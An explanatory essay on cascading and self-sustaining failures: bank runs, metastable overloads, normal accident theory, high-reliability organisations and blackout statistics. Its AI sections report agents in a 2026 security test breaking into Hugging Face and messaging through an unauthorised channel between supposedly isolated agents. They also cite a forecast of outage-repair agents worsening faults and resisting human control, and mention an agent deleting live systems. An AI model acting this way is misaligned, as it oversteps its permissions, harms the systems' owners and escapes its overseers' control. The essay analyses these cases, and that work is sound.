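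A few nervous depositors cannot cause this run. If people expect 30 withdrawals instead of 25, waiting still pays $1.76. Diamond points out that expectations have to change a lot, which requires something that nearly everyone sees and believes that others have seen. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might still expect other readers to act on it. Diamond and Dybvig's possible triggers include a bad earnings report, a run on another bank and even sunspots. Such a trigger works by being public, and it need not damage the bank. Diamond notes that a bank would therefore be wise to have a large lobby, so that passers-by don't see a queue in the street.

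In this model, the bank's promise to pay more than $1 for early withdrawals both protects depositors who need their money early and exposes the bank to runs. Paying only $1 would make the bank immune to runs, but it would also remove the protection, because depositors could get the same terms by investing in the projects themselves.

Diamond and Dybvig examine two ways to remove the bad equilibrium. The first is a circuit breaker, in which the bank announces that it will stop paying after a certain share of deposits has been withdrawn. If it stops at 25 withdrawals, everyone who waits is sure of $1.81 whatever the others do. Nobody then has a reason to run, so the bank never has to refuse anyone. This works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need cash. If 35 need it and payments stop at 25, ten people cannot get money they need. The second is government deposit insurance,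 which avoids this problem because the state can raise taxes to pay depositors. If depositors trust the insurance, the state may never have to pay out. Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge that bank managers may take more risks when the state protects their depositors, a drawback their model leaves out.

An older view, which they trace to the economist Irving Fisher, holds that depositors run because a bank's assets have already lost value. The model assumes that the bank's investments carry no risk, so every run in it is a run on a sound bank, and it can't be used to determine how often each explanation is right. It also doesn't estimate how likely a run is. It does show that a sound bank can fail this way, and that inspecting the bank's assets alone would not reveal the danger.

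### Metastable failures in computer services

A computer service can also get stuck in a bad state, even when no one's expectations are involved. A metastable failure is an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger is removed. Bronson and colleagues (2021) described the general pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, drawing on failures they had seen while running large systems of cooperating computers. The engineer Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

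The most common cause is the retry, in which a program that gets no answer to a request within a set time sends the request again. This is sensible if a single message got lost, but it adds work when the service is already overloaded.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700, and programs retry each failed request once. A fault stops the service for a minute. Every request fails and is retried, so the load doubles to 1,400. Once engineers fix the fault, the service can handle 1,000 requests a second again, but 1,400 are arriving. The queue grows until programs give up and retry before the service reaches their requests. The service then spends its time answering requests that programs have already abandoned, so almost no useful work gets done, the retries continue, and the load stays at 1,400.

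If the normal load is 450, the same fault raises it to 900. That is still below 1,000, so the queue drains once the service is running. Answers arrive in time again, the retries stop, and the load returns to 450.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that a service will always recover once the trigger has gone if its capacity exceeds its normal load even when feedback multiplies that load as much as it can. One retry can double the work, so the safe limit for the normal load here is 500. Two retries can triple it, which lowers the limit to 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe.

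The limits at 1,000 and 500 work like the two folds in the equation. As load slowly rises, the service can handle it until the load reaches 1,000. Once the service is stuck, it recovers only after the load falls below 500. To restore the service at 700 requests a second, engineers would have to turn away more than 200 of them, increase capacity to more than 1,400, or switch off the retries. After the service recovers, it can handle all 700 again.

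Between the two limits, whether the service stays overloaded depends on the trigger as well as the state. At a load of 700, the service becomes overloaded only if a surge adds at least 300 requests a second or a fault removes as much capacity. The overload also has to last long enough to keep the service from recovering. If engineers repair the fault when only 40% of requests are being retried, the load is 980 and the service recovers. Huang and colleagues describe engineers as racing to end the trigger before the feedback grows too strong.

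Operators run services above the safe limit because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database. They time out, and without answers from the database the cache cannot refill. As with the bank, the service can collapse because of the same arrangement that makes it efficient.

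#### How common they are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one inside Twitter. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had 15 major outages over a decade, and at least four were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. Where the duration is known, outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted more than three days.

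About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty settings or software, and around 35% of incidents involved a surge in load. Huang and colleagues consider the root cause to be the feedback that keeps the overload going, rather than any of these triggers. They warn that engineers who treat the trigger as the cause tend to undo it and then find that nothing improves.

The survey shows that such failures happen at many companies and can be severe, but it cannot show how often a vulnerable service fails in this way, because companies publish reports on serious outages and rarely on faults that passed. Many reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to judge which failures qualified. In one of their cases, however, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself once a very large trigger had gone, as the rule predicts. *Formal Analysis of Metastable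 Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls metastability a rare source of failure overall but a surprisingly common one in widely reported cloud outages.

#### Whether spare capacity is the right remedy

Huang and colleagues' rule suggests adding spare capacity or reducing retries. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is often a symptom of an underlying fault, in which a loop of components destabilise one another as each tries to stabilise itself after a shock. The program retries to get its answer while the server works to clear its queue, and each would settle down if the other did.

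Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Programs retried unanswered requests every four steps. The server recovered from a mild surge, but after a more severe one its backlog kept growing even though the surge had ended. Two changes removed the failure without adding capacity. One made programs wait longer before each successive retry. The other made the server handle original requests before retries, which the researchers prefer because it doesn't add that delay.

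They also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. An engineer looking only for overload could miss this type of failure. Their method lets designers prove that a system will recover from a specified class of shocks. However, they call it a modest first step, and finding such loops in large systems remains difficult.

#### Retries by AI agents

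None of Farahbakhsh and colleagues' three case studies involves an AI service, and the dated incidents in Huang and colleagues' survey end in 2021, before companies used AI agents widely. But the arithmetic applies to any program that repeats failed requests, and an agent may repeat them at several levels. If an agent tries a step in its task up to three times, and the software that carries its requests also tries each one up to three times, a single step can produce nine requests during an outage. For a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, the load that is certain to be safe then falls to about 111 requests a second.

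This is a worst case, and limiting the total number of attempts would raise the safe load again. An agent might also give up, or switch to another service and move the load there. To find out how vulnerable an AI service is, its operator would need to measure how many requests each task generates while the service is failing, because the number under normal conditions is a poor guide.

### When one system tips another

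In Brummitt and colleagues' model of coupled tipping, a system X influences a second system Y. The equation for Y has the same form as before, with its own outside conditions b and an extra term for the influence of X:

dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + 0.1x

While X is in its lower state, x is negative, which makes Y harder to tip. Just before X tips, Y would tip only if b reached about 0.44, compared with 0.385 if the two were not connected. When X jumps to its upper state, x becomes positive, so the connection now pushes Y towards tipping and lowers its tipping point to about 0.27. If b is between 0.27 and 0.44, Y tips as soon as X does. If b is only 0.2, Y stays in its lower state but is closer to tipping than before.

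A third system, Z, can tip even if Y does not. Suppose Y influences Z just as X influences Y, and b is 0.2. When X tips, Y shifts slightly without tipping, which lowers Z's tipping point from about 0.477 to 0.462. If Z's conditions lie within that range, Z tips, and the sudden change appears to hop over Y. The range is less than a tenth as wide as the one in which X tips Y directly, so a hop requires Z to be very close to tipping already. Someone looking only for a chain of tipped systems would find no connection between X and Z.

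Brummitt and colleagues applied the idea to the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in the Middle East and North Africa in December 2010. They used social and economic data to estimate how close each country was to a tipping point, and Facebook data to estimate how strongly countries influenced each other. Protests tended to spread locally but also seemed to hop over countries. This pattern fits the model but doesn't confirm it, because a shared cause such as food prices might also have led to protests in distant countries.

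### Early-warning signals

The last column of the first table suggests a way to detect an approaching fold. A small disturbance takes about ten times as long to shrink by half at a = 0.38 as at a = 0. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and Scheffer and colleagues argued for using it as a warning in a 2009 paper in *Nature*. Ordinary measurements of the system should vary more around their average, because disturbances accumulate before they fade, and each measurement should resemble the previous one more closely. In the fold equation with small random shocks, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 at a = 0 to 0.83 at a = 0.38.

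Researchers have often tested these signals on historical collapses, such as abrupt changes in past climates. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead. They simulated a population in constant conditions, so that it never approached a fold, and examined the period before each of 266 collapses caused by chance. Variation and correlation rose more often in these periods than in the simulations as a whole, because a population that dies out by chance has to take many steps downwards in quick succession, which looks like the expected signal. A researcher who studied only collapses would mistake these increases for warnings of an approaching fold.

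Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching fold to the same data. It gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they caution that the problem can still affect such methods. Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid the problem, because researchers can also count the copies that didn't collapse.

Even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms when few systems are near a tipping point. Suppose ten lakes in 1,000 are near a tipping point, and the signal appears in 80% of those lakes and 10% of the others. It will appear in eight lakes that are near a tipping point and 99 that are not.

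Recent tests of early warning signals have had mixed results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for the collapse of honey bee colonies, and *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) finds that uncertain diagnoses make it harder to detect new epidemics this way. A study of students' maths practice, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), is more favourable. Many signals that looked like false alarms preceded another major change, and almost 78% of the students with early signals later had a marked shift in their grades. But the signal shows only that the present state is becoming less stable, not whether the student is about to fail or improve.

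Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, recommend turning such trends into forecasts for a stated period, so that people can check them afterwards. They also recommend weighing the consequences of acting on a false alarm against those of missing a real one. Estimating a date from a trend requires assuming that conditions will keep changing as they have so far.

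These signals can help only if a system drifts slowly towards a fold. They would give little warning of a metastable failure, because a service at 70% of its capacity recovers promptly from every shock too small to overload it. Engineers can instead calculate the conditions that make a service vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to do this, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model. Both approaches require engineers to know how their system behaves under stress, including how often its users' programs retry failed requests.

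## Accident investigations and the theory of normal accidents

On 28 March 1979, a minor plumbing fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania grew into the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. The operators did not know how the plant's parts were affecting one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that in some systems nobody can work this out in time. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

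### Three Mile Island

High pressure keeps the water around the core of such a reactor from boiling. This water heats a second loop of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. At 4 a.m. the pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines that control some of its valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before.

The water around the core could no longer get rid of its heat, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of the water out, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed. But radioactive decay kept producing heat, at first about 6% as much as the chain reaction had, so the core still needed cooling.

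The relief valve should have closed a few seconds later. It stuck open, and the reactor lost water through it until 6:22 a.m. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. They judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed other water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was emptying.

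Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. When emergency pumps began pouring in 1,000 gallons of water a minute, an operator saw the level rising and within minutes cut the flow to less than 100.

Other readings indicated that the valve was open. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe near 200°F for some time, so the operators discounted the reading. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that recorded the alarms fell over an hour behind.

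Someone closed a backup valve after more than two hours, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. By then the top of the core was above the water, and the operators didn't turn the emergency pumps back on for nearly another hour. About half the core melted. The building around the reactor held in almost all the radioactive material, and according to the NRC, people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

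### Why Perrow blamed the system

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of his theory, attributes the accident to four failures. A *Book Review* written for a university course lists them as the stopped pumps, two closed valves that blocked the backup water supply, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. All four occurred within 13 seconds. Perrow points out that three of them had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by doing what their training had taught them. (The blocked backup supply mattered less than the others. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay did little harm beyond adding to the confusion.)

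After the accident, the industry improved its equipment and started a new training programme. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow called such steps useful but minor. They help if the same faults occur again, but he expected the next serious accident to come from a combination of faults that nobody had prepared for.

The US President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put more weight on avoidable mistakes. It found that the core would have survived, even with the relief valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It also found that the manufacturer and the regulator had ignored several warnings.

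One of those warnings came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. The plant suffered no serious damage, but the reactor was running at 9% of full power and the operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Three Mile Island was running at 97% and lost water for 142 minutes. The trigger and the operators' mistake were nearly the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome came from the power level, the time the operators took to notice the open valve, or both. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned in a memo that the Ohio incident might well have damaged the fuel at full power.

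Physics Today quotes the commission as saying that, given all these deficiencies, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". On this view, better training, clearer instruments and a regulator that passed on warnings could have prevented the accident. Perrow thought that even a plant without those deficiencies would eventually have such an accident. A single accident at a badly run plant cannot settle this disagreement.

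### The grid and the problem of control

Perrow sorts systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a linear system, parts affect each other in an expected and visible order, as on an assembly line. In a complex system, a part may serve several purposes or sit close to unrelated parts, and operators often have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, because a fault in the first stage also disrupts the second.

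| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to what Perrow calls system accidents, in which small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail disastrously, but it is simple enough that engineers can understand why it failed. Universities are complex and full of unexpected interactions, but their loose coupling lets them find another lecturer or postpone a decision when something goes wrong. Perrow distinguishes system accidents from component failure accidents, which are far more common and which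 people could prevent.

Complex, tightly coupled systems are also hard to control. When something unexpected happens, the operators closest to it are the most likely to understand it, so they need the freedom to act. But in a tightly coupled system, one operator's action quickly affects everyone else, and only people at the top can see the whole system, so it also needs central control and fixed procedures. Perrow saw no clear way to combine central control with freedom for operators, short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. He therefore recommended redesigning some dangerous systems, scaling others back and abandoning the rest.

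A system's position on the grid can change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled when new rules kept aircraft further apart and gave them separate routes.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began to study organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. On an aircraft carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and soon moves on. Yet serious accidents seemed rare for such dangerous work. The researchers found similar records in air traffic control and power grid management, and called organisations like these "high-reliability organisations".

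Their explanation answers Perrow's problem of control. On the carriers, senior officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but whoever had the relevant skill made the decisions when the pace rose, and in an emergency everyone took up a rehearsed role. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that training and shared culture make this possible, because people who have learned to judge a situation in the same way can act separately but consistently. Weick also argued that such organisations use simulations and stories to learn about dangerous errors without making them. Several people check each critical task, so that one person's slip does not become an accident.

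This seriously challenges Perrow because it suggests that the same technology can be safe or dangerous depending on how people run it. The researchers also observed ordinary workdays, whereas Perrow relied on accounts of accidents.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these organisations are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with few links between them. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. By the researchers' own account, the crews knew almost everything about the technology they used. Safe operation in these conditions fits Perrow's theory as well as it fits the researchers' own. Dulac and colleagues also note that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared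 with many other risky activities.

They add that junior sailors can stop a landing but cannot order one. This works because a plane that does not land can usually go round and try again. At Three Mile Island, stopping was the dangerous choice, because the operators did the most harm when they cut back the emergency pumps.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no American weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion and no false alarm had started a war. But Perrow also expects catastrophes to be rare, so the good record was consistent with both theories. Sagan therefore studied near misses, asking whether backups worked independently and whether the military learned from its errors and actually put safety first.

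One of the near misses began early on 3 June 1980. Screens at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off from Hawaii. But screens at different command posts showed conflicting information. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert. The same false warning appeared three days later.

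Engineers traced the false warning to a failed computer chip that cost 46 cents. The warning centre tested its lines to the command posts by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Both theories can explain part of this incident. The fault spread through a feature that engineers had added to make the system more reliable, as Perrow would expect. Trained people then used a separate source of information to catch the error, which fits the high-reliability researchers' view. Their success also depended on having a few minutes to check and no other reason to expect an attack. If the chip had failed during a crisis, they might have found the same warnings harder to dismiss.

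Sagan also studied a 1968 bomber crash in Greenland. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. That January, the bomber on duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have cut off contact with both the base and the bomber at once, exactly as in a real attack, so the backup had created a new way for a false alarm to occur.

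Perrow reports that Sagan judged high-reliability theory to be weaker than normal accident theory. Perrow was a party to the dispute, but Sagan also amended Perrow's theory by giving more weight to the limits of what people can understand and to the interests of groups within the military, which often kept the military from learning from accidents. These factors concern organisations rather than how a machine's parts fit together, and they would make accidents more likely in simple systems too.

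### Objections to the theory

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined, and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow's own classifications support the first point. He says that the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) questions whether the theory fits even Three Mile Island, Perrow's founding case, and offers management failures as an alternative explanation to technological inevitability.

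The problem with definitions affects how people use the theory. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) presents the same four disasters as perfect confirmation of Perrow's warnings. Perrow and the high-reliability researchers put aircraft carriers in different parts of the grid, and there is no agreed measure to show who is right. If analysts decide how complex a system was only after it fails, the theory will appear to fit every accident.

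Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but reject Perrow's pessimism. They say he considers only one way to make a system safer, adding backups, which they agree makes it more complex. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also make a system safer, and often simpler, by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary links, or fitting an interlock that makes a dangerous action impossible.

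Leveson also argues that accidents can occur when no part fails. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs had worked as designed, and the software had followed its specification. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. For each system, she asks what must never happen (such as the engines shutting down before landing), who or what is supposed to prevent it, and whether that person or component gets the information needed to do so.

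This approach can also explain why an accident happens when it does. In Walkerton, Canada, contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made about 2,400 ill. The government had closed its testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the relevant ministries. Dulac and colleagues say that systems commonly drift in this way into a state where a small deviation can cause a catastrophe, and that if one event had not triggered the loss, another would have.

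That is the clearest claim in this literature that the state of a system matters more than the trigger, and it resembles the slow approach to a fold. It is hard to test, because nobody can observe the accident that another trigger would have caused. "Inadequate control" has a similar weakness to "complexity", since any accident shows that someone or something failed to prevent it. But engineers can use Leveson's method before an accident to list the controls a system needs and check whether they exist.

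### What a study of disasters can prove

Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have made the difference.

Suppose five out of 100 plants have accidents, and investigators find a confusing alarm panel at all five. If 90 of the 100 plants have such panels, there is a 58% chance that all five accidents would happen at plants with them even if the panels had no effect. If only 20 plants have them, that chance is about 1 in 4,900, and the panels deserve close attention. Investigators who visit only the five plants cannot tell how common the panels are. The high-reliability researchers had the opposite problem, because they chose organisations with good records and could not know how many others had the same habits and failed anyway.

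A single accident can prove that something is possible. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner and the regulator had agreed that even a large leak would not produce a significant amount of hydrogen for weeks. In the accident, a smaller leak produced enough for a fire or explosion within ten hours, which showed that planners had to take hydrogen seriously.

Counting the triggers that did not lead to disaster gives better evidence of how often triggers do. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind, crowded housing nearby and people with no warning. Perrow concludes that it is very hard to have a catastrophe. This count is more useful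 than any account of Bhopal alone for judging how much depends on the trigger and how much on the conditions around it.

A short record without accidents is also weak evidence. At the time of Three Mile Island, US reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years in total, but according to the *Book Review*, fewer than 35 of those were with reactors as large as the one that failed. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every 12 reactor-years. More years of data would make it possible to test claims about lower rates. But *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* notes that no record without a normal accident can rule out a future one, so the claim that one will happen "eventually" can't be disproved.

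### Where AI belongs on the grid

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, classes many AI systems with nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled. These AI systems are complex because even their developers cannot fully predict or explain how a neural network will behave. They are tightly coupled when they act too fast for a person to step in, as in financial trading or cyberattacks. Maas worries most about military competition, where AI systems on opposing sides might escalate a conflict by accident. Researchers have since explored this danger in simulated crises.

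He makes an exception for AI whose output passes through slow human institutions. A court that receives a biased risk score has time to question it before sentencing, so human review can work there. He also warns that automatic monitors can fail unnoticed or make people trust a system too much, and that developers may not learn from near misses if they can't recognize them. His suggested remedies include slowing systems down outside the settings they were designed for, using different kinds of AI side by side, and sharing incident reports.

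Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agree that AI is complex but say that it was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed the output of one model into another. They expected that to change. Translation software, for example, once worked in several steps, and developers could check for errors after each one. Now a single neural network does the whole translation, so there are no intermediate steps to check. They add two risks that Perrow's grid does not cover. Unlike a reactor, an AI model is available to almost anyone, and people deploy AI systems known to work only part of the time.

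The two papers disagree about coupling largely because they consider different uses. A language model is loosely coupled to the world when it drafts a letter for someone to read, but the same model is tightly coupled if it can send payments on its own. Bianchi and colleagues recognise this when they suggest that a car controlled through a language model should ask the driver to confirm each action. An AI system's place on the grid therefore depends on what its users allow it to do, and can change quickly even if the model stays the same.

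In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues could still say that AI systems were not able to take on tasks they were not designed for, but companies have since given AI agents much more freedom to act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Although this was not a chain of component failures, it shows that a system's design can be a misleading guide to its place on the grid, because anyone who judged the coupling from the design of the test would have concluded that there was none.

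### AI agents that repair outages

Some engineers now want AI agents to deal with outages before any human does. Boris Tane, whose company is based on this idea, proposes that agents investigate alerts, fix what they can, and call a person only when they meet something new. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, discusses the proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects that it will often work, but worries about cases where an agent does not recognise that a problem is beyond its abilities, keeps trying to fix it, and makes it worse.

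Hochstein argues that a control system must be complex to handle many different situations, which is why AI agents might be good at the job. But their complexity also makes the combined system harder to understand when something goes wrong. The people eventually called in would face a fault too difficult for the agents, along with the effects of everything the agents had tried. They might even have to fight the agents for control. Hochstein cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would.

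This is a forecast, and Hochstein does not describe an outage that happened this way. How much danger agents add also depends on what they replace, since tired engineers make outages worse too. At Three Mile Island, the people in the control room spent two hours acting on a mistaken diagnosis, and Perrow credits a newcomer's insight with saving the rest of the core. Someone who joins an outage late may also see what the first responders have missed, but they need to know what the agents have changed and be able to stop them from changing anything else.

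The rule on aircraft carriers suggests that an agent might have permission to undo a recent software update, which engineers can easily reinstall, but not to delete a database. Even undoing an update requires care, because switching something off is not always safe, as the operators at Three Mile Island found. An article on AIhub argues that when an agent does delete a company's live systems, calling it "autonomous behavior" hides the role of the people who decided what the agent could do. To learn from such an outage, investigators would need to record which permissions the agent had, who granted them, and whether other agents had used the same permissions without causing harm.

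## What records of blackouts show about large failures

Accident investigators usually start with a disaster, but North American utilities have to report every blackout above a certain size, whatever caused it. Blackout reports are the best long-term record of cascades because they also cover hundreds of failures that few people remember.

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) analysed 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. The reporting rules covered, among other events, an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts (MW) for more than 15 minutes, or a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for at least an hour. The researchers measured size in three ways: the power lost, the number of customers affected, and the energy that customers went without.

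The probability of a blackout fell with its size roughly as a power law on all three measures. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) puts the exponent for these years between 1.3 and 2.0. It also lists exponents of about 1.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 1.7 for Norway and 1.8 for China.

An exponent of 2 means that if you sort blackouts into size bands that each span a factor of ten, each band holds a tenth as many blackouts as the band below. With an exponent of 1.3, each band holds half as many. The table shows what an exponent of 2 implies for an imaginary record of 1,110 blackouts, none above 100,000 MW. For comparison, it also shows an exponential distribution with the same number of blackouts above 1,000 MW.

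| Size of blackout (MW) | Number under a power law | Total MW lost | Number under an exponential | Total MW lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 256,000 | 1,000 | 390,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 | 256,000 | 110 | 153,000 |
| Above 10,000 | 10 | 256,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

Under the power law, blackouts ten times as large are ten times rarer, so every size band contributes the same expected loss. If blackout sizes followed the exponential instead, we would expect only one blackout above 10,000 MW in about 100 million such records. Yet a blackout in western North America in August 1996 cut off 30,390 MW, and one in the north-east in August 2003 cut off 61,800 MW.

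### The risk from large blackouts

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, extended the record to 2006 and corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. They found that blackouts ten times as large were about 7 to 14 times rarer, depending on the region and how size was measured.

They then compared the risk from medium blackouts in the western grid (100 to 1,000 MW) with the risk from large ones (over 1,000 MW). Only 26% of the blackouts above 100 MW were large. Because large blackouts tend to last longer, the researchers assumed that cost is proportional to the number of megawatts lost raised to the exponent 1.5. On that assumption, large blackouts carried almost 12 times as much risk as medium ones. If cost is instead proportional to the megawatts lost, they carried between two and three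 times as much.

The researchers also added a hypothetical 150,000 MW blackout of the whole western grid to the record. This one event raised the estimated risk from large blackouts by a factor of two to five, so the estimate depends heavily on whether such an event is included. Blackouts in local distribution networks have heavy tails too, and *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) argues that the largest possible blackout is probably not in the data yet.

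Average blackout size is a poor guide to such a system. The western grid had about five blackouts above 100 MW a year, with a long-run average size of about 1,500 MW. But in two years out of three, the year's average would be below 1,000 MW, because a few rare, very large blackouts account for so much of the total. Even a ten-year average would fall within 500 MW of the long-run average only about half the time. Carreras and his co-authors therefore advise against using average blackout size at all.

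### Whether the tail is really a power law

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warned in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009) that a line that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law. Their method estimates where the tail begins and how steep it is, then tests whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data. Carreras and colleagues applied it to data on power lost and customers affected in the east, the west and North America as a whole. Five of the six data sets passed. The data on power lost in the east did not, and they attributed this to a shortage of large blackouts.

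Other distributions might also fit the records, such as a lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell-shaped curve. A lognormal and a power law can be similar over the range of most recorded blackouts but differ most at the largest sizes, where there is the least data. For example, a lognormal can be chosen so that blackouts above 10,000 MW are 12 times rarer than those above 1,000 MW, much as in the records. Blackouts above 100,000 MW are then 39 times rarer than those above 10,000 MW, whereas under a power law they are again 12 times rarer.

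How quickly blackouts become rarer as they get larger is also uncertain. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (Biswas and Goehring, 2018) reports that published estimates for the number of US customers affected imply that blackouts ten times as large are 6 to 20 times rarer. If cost is proportional to size, each larger size band contributes less expected loss than the one before only if this factor exceeds ten. The finding that large western blackouts carried more risk than medium ones is more reliable, because it comes from adding up recorded blackouts rather than from a fitted curve.

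### Evidence on trigger and state

About half of the 427 blackouts in the 2004 analysis were related to weather. When Carreras and colleagues removed those blackouts, the distribution of sizes hardly changed. Storms and other triggers, such as equipment faults, therefore led to much the same mix of small and large blackouts. The 2016 update also found that the times between blackouts were consistent with triggers arriving at random, at a slowly changing rate.

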